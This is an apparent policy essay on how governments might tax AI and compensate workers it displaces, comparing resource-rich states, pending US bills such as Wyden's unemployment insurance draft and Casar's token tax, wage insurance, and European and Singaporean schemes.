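Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments serve their people partly because of what people do deliberately, such as voting, and partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The second reason may matter more. The high taxes on the rich during the world wars fit this claim. Pensioners seem to contradict it, because they do little paid work and no fighting, yet receive much of the welfare budget. But governments promised them those pensions when they were workers, and today's workers expect the same treatment.

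If states need people less, the argument continues, people lose influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states with rentier states, which live on income from a resource rather than taxes on their people's work. A government with oil revenue has less reason to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to keep powerful groups loyal. A government funded by AI could be in the same position, and might also have automated police. One objection is that politicians who need votes must still serve voters, whoever pays the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less if officials relied on AI advice that few people understood.

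Two further premises explain why the damage might spread. AI would act on existing harmful incentives more effectively, and those with power in one area can use it to gain more in another, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying for rules that increase them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources, possibly including what they need to survive. That conclusion is much less certain than the premises, because it requires many safeguards to fail together and nobody to repair them in time.

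The argument is awkward for supporters of compensation, because redistribution could worsen the problem it is supposed to solve. The state needs the taxes that a worker pays. If she lives instead on a payment financed by AI, she depends on a state that needs little from her.

### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf states

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled resource wealth well. Both men and women could vote there by 1913, more than fifty years before the country found oil. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits and has saved much of the proceeds in a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion. Governments aim to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year. But taxes on wages and consumption still pay for most public spending, and Norway still drafts young people into the army. Norway shows that an established democracy can manage a windfall, but its government has always depended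 on its people's work.

Alaska shows how a government can cut a promised payment. Since 1976 the state's constitution has protected the principal of its oil fund, but not the dividend that residents receive. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, so it funds the dividend, schools and other services from much of the same money. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, the same amount as in 1982 before adjusting for inflation. Voters have preserved the dividend, but its size is too unpredictable for residents to rely on.

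The Gulf monarchies are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not tax their citizens' wages, but they provide free health care, cheap energy and many public jobs. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may therefore still provide for them generously. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in extra spending. His citizens could not vote him out, but they could protest, and automated policing might weaken that threat too. In Qatar and the Emirates, most residents are foreign workers, who have little claim on the oil money even though both economies depend on them.

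The Gulf states' ruling families were in power before oil money arrived, so these states do not prove that it causes autocracy. The political scientist Michael Ross finds that oil helps autocracies survive, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, find no such effect. Neither finding settles what would happen in an established democracy. Norway supports the view that institutions built before oil wealth arrives can survive it, but Venezuela had held competitive elections for forty years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and its democracy later collapsed.

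An institution's details probably matter as much as its age. Alaska's experience suggests that a payment politicians set each year is weaker than a right written into a constitution. Shares in citizens' own names would be harder to withdraw than either, although people would still need courts to enforce their ownership. Irwin and colleagues want AI taxes in place before governments lose the incentive to pass them. History gives limited grounds for optimism that this will happen. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that the great past tax reforms responded to changes in the economy, sometimes belatedly.

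### When the profits are in another country

The examples so far assume that the country losing wages can also tax the profits. Suppose instead that foreign AI companies receive the extra 35 of capital income in the first example and pay no local tax on it. Revenue then falls from 30 to about 26, even though output has risen by a quarter. Bastani and colleagues similarly find that if foreigners own the additional capital, automation worsens the budget even when the government does not expand public services.

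*Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) points out that small countries have the least power to tax companies that can move abroad, and often pay more to borrow. In its simulation of a $1,000 monthly payment, the poorer OECD members would find the payment hardest to afford. If half the population is in the workforce, paying this amount to a tenth of workers costs 3% of output where output per person is $20,000, but less than 1% where it is $80,000.

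In another, more reassuring simulation, they find that no OECD country's budget suffers if AI adds more than 1% a year to growth, even when unemployment rises by 20 percentage points. But this assumes that revenue grows as fast as the economy, and the EU model suggests that it would not. The simulation also assumes the same growth in every country, wherever the AI companies are based.

A country can try to tax AI where people use it. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), ordinary corporate tax raises nothing, while a levy on AI's value raises about 3.7% of output and a tax on profits sent abroad about 3.9%, wherever the servers are. A high levy shrinks its own base somewhat because companies supply less AI. The model doesn't test whether a government could keep such a tax under foreign pressure. Several countries already tax the local revenue of foreign technology companies, and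 the United States has threatened them with tariffs. Canada dropped its version in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries, such as the EU, could resist that pressure better than a single country could.

Even a tax on use would not help every country that loses jobs. Well over a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with software, the bank uses the AI in the United States, and the developer may earn its profit there too. The Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, and gains nothing new to tax. It could buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's fund does, but it has no comparable savings. Its displaced workers might have to rely on help from American taxpayers, though they cannot vote in American elections.

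## Proposals to compensate workers displaced by AI, and who backs them

Members of the US Congress have introduced bills to help workers displaced by AI, but none of the main ones has become law. Many would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Three Democrats want to go further. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would strengthen state unemployment insurance. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would make the technology industry pay for new jobs and training.

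### Wyden's unemployment insurance bill

States now decide how much unemployment benefit to pay and for how long, and some pay very little. In October 2026 Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft law that would set national minimums, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly payment would be at least 75% of a worker's average pay in her best recent quarter, up to a cap that each state would set at no less than two-thirds of its average weekly wage.

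These rules would apply to laid-off workers whatever caused the layoff. Benefits would also last longer in a slump, and could run for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). National unemployment has been that high in only four periods since 1948, most recently in 2020. In November 2026 it was 4%. AI could displace many people without triggering the longer benefits, especially if they took worse jobs or had never found a first one.

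Two other parts of the draft are for people whom ordinary benefits serve badly. A programme called Transition Wages would support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake puts its length at 26 extra weeks, but also cites a report that the income support could last up to two years. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) also describes a jobseeker's allowance that would cover people outside regular insurance, such as gig workers.

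The allowance could matter most to young graduates. The bill's 2025 predecessor would have made it available to "new entrants to the labor force", according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025). A 2021 version set the allowance at $250 a week. That is far below a junior programmer's salary, but unemployment insurance currently pays these graduates nothing.

Employers would still fund regular benefits through their contributions, while the federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits, which it now shares with the states. Wyden has drafted a separate tax bill to raise money for displaced workers. It would impose an excise tax on data center operators and end several of their tax breaks, including research credits and immediate deductions for the cost of new equipment.

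States would have until 1 January 2028 to adopt the main benefit standards. If the faster AI forecasts are right, even a law passed early in 2027 might take effect after the technology it was meant to address has arrived.

### Charging AI companies for jobs and training

Senator Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies to finance an AI Horizon Fund for training and apprenticeships. It would also expand national service jobs and strengthen unemployment benefits. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, lists Gene Sperling among the bill's supporters. Sperling prefers creating jobs to sending cheques, and he thinks national service could give entry-level workers "squeezed out by AI" the experience that employers no longer offer them.

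Representative Casar would put nearly all the money into employment. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from his office, describes a Work Protection Administration that would give grants to states, cities, unions and non-profits to hire people to build housing, modernise infrastructure and provide child care and elder care. Large AI companies would pay a tax on either the value of the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever tax was higher. A company that ran an open model itself would pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs.

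The tax rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment was at or below 5%, and would rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A 3% tax on $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion. If each public job cost $60,000 a year in wages and overheads, that would pay for 50,000 jobs, about a third of the 142,393 job cuts that American employers blamed on AI between January and November. The higher rates would help in a crisis, but only after unemployment had risen and officials had collected the tax and found projects to fund.

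Casar wants the tax rate to rise until the programme creates jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. In The American Prospect, he compares the tax to the fee, adjusted every quarter, that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poor households. He accepts that the tax might slow the adoption of AI, but sees this as partly a benefit because workers would have longer to adapt. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat easier to run than it would be, because officials know how many households claim the telephone subsidy but would struggle to count the jobs AI had eliminated.

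Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has proposed a bill that would not require that count. His Ready to Work Act would create temporary paid jobs for the roughly two million Americans in long-term unemployment, whatever the cause (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has the most radical plan, which Osmonbekov describes as a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. Americans would own the shares whether or not they ever lost a job, much as Meidner intended for Swedish workers, and the companies' current owners would have at least as much reason to fight the plan as Swedish owners had to fight his.

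| Proposal | What sets it off | Who would qualify | What they would receive | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden, regular benefits | A layoff for any reason | Insured workers | At least 26 weeks of benefit, and up to 52 in a slump | Employers and the federal government | Draft, October 2026 |
| Wyden, Transition Wages | Displacement by AI | Workers who retrain | Income for an extra 26 weeks or more | Federal government, with a proposed data center tax | Draft, October 2026 |
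| Kelly | Job loss or a need for new skills | Displaced workers, apprentices and people starting out | Training, service jobs and better unemployment benefits | Large technology companies | Introduced, September 2026 |
| Casar | In force from the start, growing with unemployment | People whom funded projects hire | A wage for as long as the job lasts | Large AI companies | Introduced, August 2026 |
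| Van Hollen | A long spell out of work | All long-term unemployed | A temporary paid job | Federal government | Introduced, September 2026 |

### Transition insurance and one worker's losses

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan, presents a costed plan for workers hit by AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it. Litan has worked on this kind of protection for decades. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance that would pay displaced workers half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 a year, for two years from the date of the layoff. Payments would begin only once workers had new jobs, which would give them a reason to take one quickly.

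To apply the 2001 terms to one case, suppose a Florida insurance company replaces a claims analyst who earns $78,000 a year, or $1,500 a week. She is out of work for six months and then takes a job at $60,000. Over two years she earns $90,000 instead of $156,000, a loss of $66,000.

A laid-off Florida worker who had earned $1,500 a week would get at most $275 a week in state unemployment benefits, normally for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in total. Wyden's draft would replace 75% of her old pay, or $1,125 a week, but the state's cap would probably limit her to less. If Florida's average weekly wage were $1,350, the lowest cap the draft allows would give her $900 a week for 26 weeks. If she then took a job paying $18,000 a year less than her old one, wage insurance on the 2001 terms would pay half the difference, or $9,000 a year, for the remaining 18 months.

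| Scheme | Payments over two years | Share of her $66,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's present unemployment insurance | $3,300 | 5% |
| Present insurance plus wage insurance | $16,800 | 25% |
| Wyden's minimum benefits | $23,400 | 35% |
| Wyden's minimum benefits plus wage insurance | $36,900 | 56% |

Paying $13,500 in wage insurance to each of the 142,393 workers whose employers blamed AI for cutting their jobs this year would cost about $1.9 billion. Covering a million workers would cost $13.5 billion, which the federal government could easily afford. Covering everyone who lost a job would cost much more, although the age-limited wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance brought the government more money than it cost.

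The analyst does fairly well under the two schemes together because within six months she found a job that pays most of her old salary. Wage insurance would pay her nothing if nobody hired her, so it suits an economy in which AI moves people into worse jobs but would be nearly useless if AI could do all office work.

### What Europe and Singapore offer

Most displaced workers in western Europe would start from a better position. In Germany, an analyst under 50 who had contributed for at least two years could draw 60% of her net pay for a year, or 67% if she had children. Denmark pays insured workers for up to two years. New graduates there can also claim a reduced benefit for up to a year, even if they have never had a job, provided they join an unemployment fund soon after their course ends. A country that wanted to compensate the young people who seem to be losing most from AI could copy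 this rule.

The European Union has a small fund for displaced workers, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which started in 2007. A member state can usually apply when a company and its suppliers lay off at least 200 workers within four months. The fund pays most of the cost of retraining, advice and related allowances, while national governments pay unemployment benefit. In 2024 EU governments cut its maximum budget from €186 million a year to €30 million, both in 2018 prices. At €5,000 a worker, €30 million would help 6,000 people a year in a union of about 450 million.

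The fund's rules are a more useful precedent than its budget. Governments originally had to show that globalisation had caused the layoffs. Since 2021 they have only had to show a large restructuring, so a bank that replaced 200 clerks with software would qualify without proof of the cause. The fund would not cover a bank that only stopped hiring.

European unions have called for the return of SURE, under which the EU lent governments €98 billion during the pandemic. The loans mainly funded short-time work schemes, in which the state replaces part of the pay workers lose when their employers cut their hours. Such schemes would do little for workers whose employers do not plan to restore their hours. Governments would also have to repay the loans.

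Singapore long avoided unemployment benefits because its leaders thought they discouraged work. In April 2025 it began paying up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lost their jobs involuntarily and had earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average. The payments fall from S$1,500 in the first month to S$750 in each of the last three, and recipients have to train, apply for jobs or attend career coaching to get them. Applicants don't have to prove what caused the layoff, but they need a recent work record, which excludes graduates looking for a first job.

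### Should the cause of a job loss matter?

Wyden's draft would pay ordinary benefits regardless of why a worker was laid off, but Transition Wages would depend on the cause. American policy researchers disagree about which approach is better.

Supporters of separate AI insurance think existing unemployment insurance is too weak for a large and lasting shock. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that it doesn't cover many freelancers and gig workers. It also objects that states cap how much an employer's contributions can rise after layoffs, so a company that dismisses many people may not pay the full cost of their benefits. *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If AI caused widespread and permanent joblessness, the emphasis would move from insurance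 to an income guarantee.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes raising unemployment benefits and widening eligibility for everyone who loses a job. The institute, a research organisation close to the unions, warns that a separate AI programme would have trouble deciding who was eligible and would depend on Congress to renew it. Trade Adjustment Assistance had both problems and no longer accepts new workers. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favours repairing ordinary unemployment insurance, though one reader asked what should happen if AI eventually replaced all human labour.

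A rough calculation illustrates both sides' concerns. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs, 20,000 of them because of AI, and each successful claimant receives $20,000. If officials could always identify the cause, the programme would cost $400 million. If they were right 80% of the time, they would approve 16,000 of the workers displaced by AI and 16,000 of the others. The programme would then cost $640 million, half of it paid to people AI had not displaced, and 4,000 workers displaced by AI would get nothing. Paying all 100,000 would cost $2 billion and leave nobody out.

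The separate programme is therefore much cheaper even when officials make many mistakes, so it may appeal to a Congress short of money. But 80% accuracy is probably optimistic, because many layoffs have several causes. Most of the $1.36 billion saved would also come from people who need the money as badly as those who qualify.

Employers' evidence about why they cut jobs would also become less reliable once money depended on it. A company would blame weak sales if blaming AI raised its insurance contributions, but it might blame AI for every layoff if that entitled departing staff to extra benefits at public expense.

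Singling out AI does have a political advantage, because it gives legislators a reason to tax a profitable industry, and Chueri found that robot taxes are popular with people who fear for their jobs. A government could use that advantage by taxing AI companies and spending the money on everyone who loses a job, without investigating individual layoffs. The tax office would need to identify the companies, but the unemployment office already identifies people without work. Most of Wyden's package could work this way. However, Congress could later spend the AI tax on something else, and the unemployed might have no special claim to it.

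*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining for the government, so that the benefits have permanent defenders. Workers would deal with a union when they needed help, even if their employer had never recognised one. Belgian unions have kept their membership high partly by running unemployment benefits. In the United States, the plan might make unemployment insurance more secure under Democrats and less secure under Republicans, who would be reluctant to fund union recruitment.

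### Who supports what

Wyden's co-sponsors are Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. The draft also has the support of three groups that know the subject well but cannot mobilize millions of voters. The National Employment Law Project campaigns for better benefits, the Economic Security Project for cash payments, and Employ America for full employment.

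Kelly has assembled a broader group of supporters. The presidents of the Teamsters, whose members include many drivers and warehouse workers, and of the American Federation of Teachers endorsed his bill, as did local unions in Arizona. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who now runs RAISE US, also endorsed it. The bill's best-known religious supporter is the Reverend Al Sharpton, who leads a civil rights organisation. His endorsement may help with black voters, but it carries less weight than the Catholic workers in Adenauer's party did, because no Democratic leader expects Sharpton's followers to defect over AI policy.

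The Teamsters and the teachers also have members whose jobs AI threatens less immediately than those of analysts and programmers. Their support for displaced office workers, whom they mostly don't represent, is encouraging if it lasts. But in past bargains, workers who kept their jobs tended to put their own interests first, and Kelly's bill could allow the same because it would fund training for people who already have jobs.

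AI companies have mostly supported measures that others would pay for. Google has endorsed eight bipartisan proposals, including better data on AI and jobs and tax credits for training, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. Anthropic has called for training grants and wage insurance in its milder scenarios. In its policy framework, it also warns that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor", which would be a much larger problem than training grants could solve. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI told Osmonbekov whether it supported the taxes proposed in Congress, though both companies have suggested taxes of their own.

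Some technology leaders have been more willing to support a tax on tokens. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots because the present tax system encourages companies to replace people. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, says his firm would pay a 10% tax on tokens. Both men would bear far less of the cost than a leading AI developer would.

Businesses have put some money into private help. Raimondo raised $500 million for RAISE US, whose partners include Bank of America and Anthropic, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. She opposes both slowing AI and paying a universal basic income. Her fund would come to about $3,500 for each of this year's 142,393 announced AI job cuts, which could pay for a short course but not cover a year of lost wages. Leadership Now's *Business Plan for America*, from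 a group of business leaders, supports an updated safety net and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

Centrist Democrats fall between these groups. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* starts with training but also includes a national minimum for unemployment benefits, automatic triggers and federal wage insurance. It overlaps with Wyden's proposal on benefits and with Anthropic's on wage insurance, so it may be the easiest plan for most of these backers to accept, though they would still have to agree on who pays for it.

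### Where the two parties agree

Republicans and Democrats agree most clearly on gathering information. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, sponsored by Republican Senators Jim Banks and Jon Husted and Democratic Senators Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper, would track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, improve official forecasts and study rapid retraining. Other bills from members of both parties would require large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

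The parties can also agree to spend modest sums on training. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a tax credit covering 30% of what a company spends on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The employer would receive the credit, and only for workers it chose to train. A company that had replaced its analysts with software could still claim the credit for training its remaining staff to use that software.

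None of these bills would cover a displaced worker's living costs, such as rent. Bipartisan support weakens when a bill would raise taxes or give people money while they are out of work. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon make the conservative argument that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions of people idle. *Resilient by Design* replies that research generally finds such effects to be limited, and that they would matter less if there were few jobs to take. Hyman's results for retraining and wage insurance also suggest that earlier programs worked better than Gramm and Solon claim.

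Better data could eventually help displaced workers, because legislators find it harder to ignore losses that appear in official figures. But Parliament refused to help the handloom weavers despite having excellent information about them.

### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families* (Harris, 2026). The current bills will have expired, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but from a stronger position. Wyden would normally become chairman of the Finance Committee, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance. Before the election, Blake thought his draft was unlikely to succeed because Republicans controlled that committee.

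The election result was hardly a mandate to compensate workers displaced by AI. Seth Harris, a former acting labor secretary, thinks voters were punishing Republicans over the cost of living rather than showing enthusiasm for Democrats. He wants ten laws passed within a hundred days to cut costs, raise wages and give workers more power. Unemployment insurance would compete for time and money with measures that help many more voters immediately.

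Democrats also lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. A special budget procedure lets a simple majority pass tax and spending measures, and Democrats used it to extend pandemic unemployment benefits in 2021. But the procedure excludes provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget, which might rule out some of Wyden's requirements for state programmes.

President Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. If Democrats had 235 seats in the House, they would need 55 Republicans to reach 290. In June 2026, 20 House Republicans voted for a bill to help newly unionised workers get a first contract sooner (Hsu, 2026, *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans*). That many Republicans could give a compromise a comfortable majority in the House, but they could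 not overturn a veto. A recession might change Trump's position, since he signed the 2020 unemployment supplement when sudden job losses made it very hard to refuse.

States already set the level and length of unemployment benefits, and Democrats now hold a majority of governorships. A willing legislature could adopt Wyden's proposed minimums, or create an allowance for graduates, before Congress acts. But state governments worry that higher contributions will drive employers elsewhere. The states with the lowest benefits are also mostly Republican, and workers in Florida would gain nothing if Illinois raised its benefit cap.
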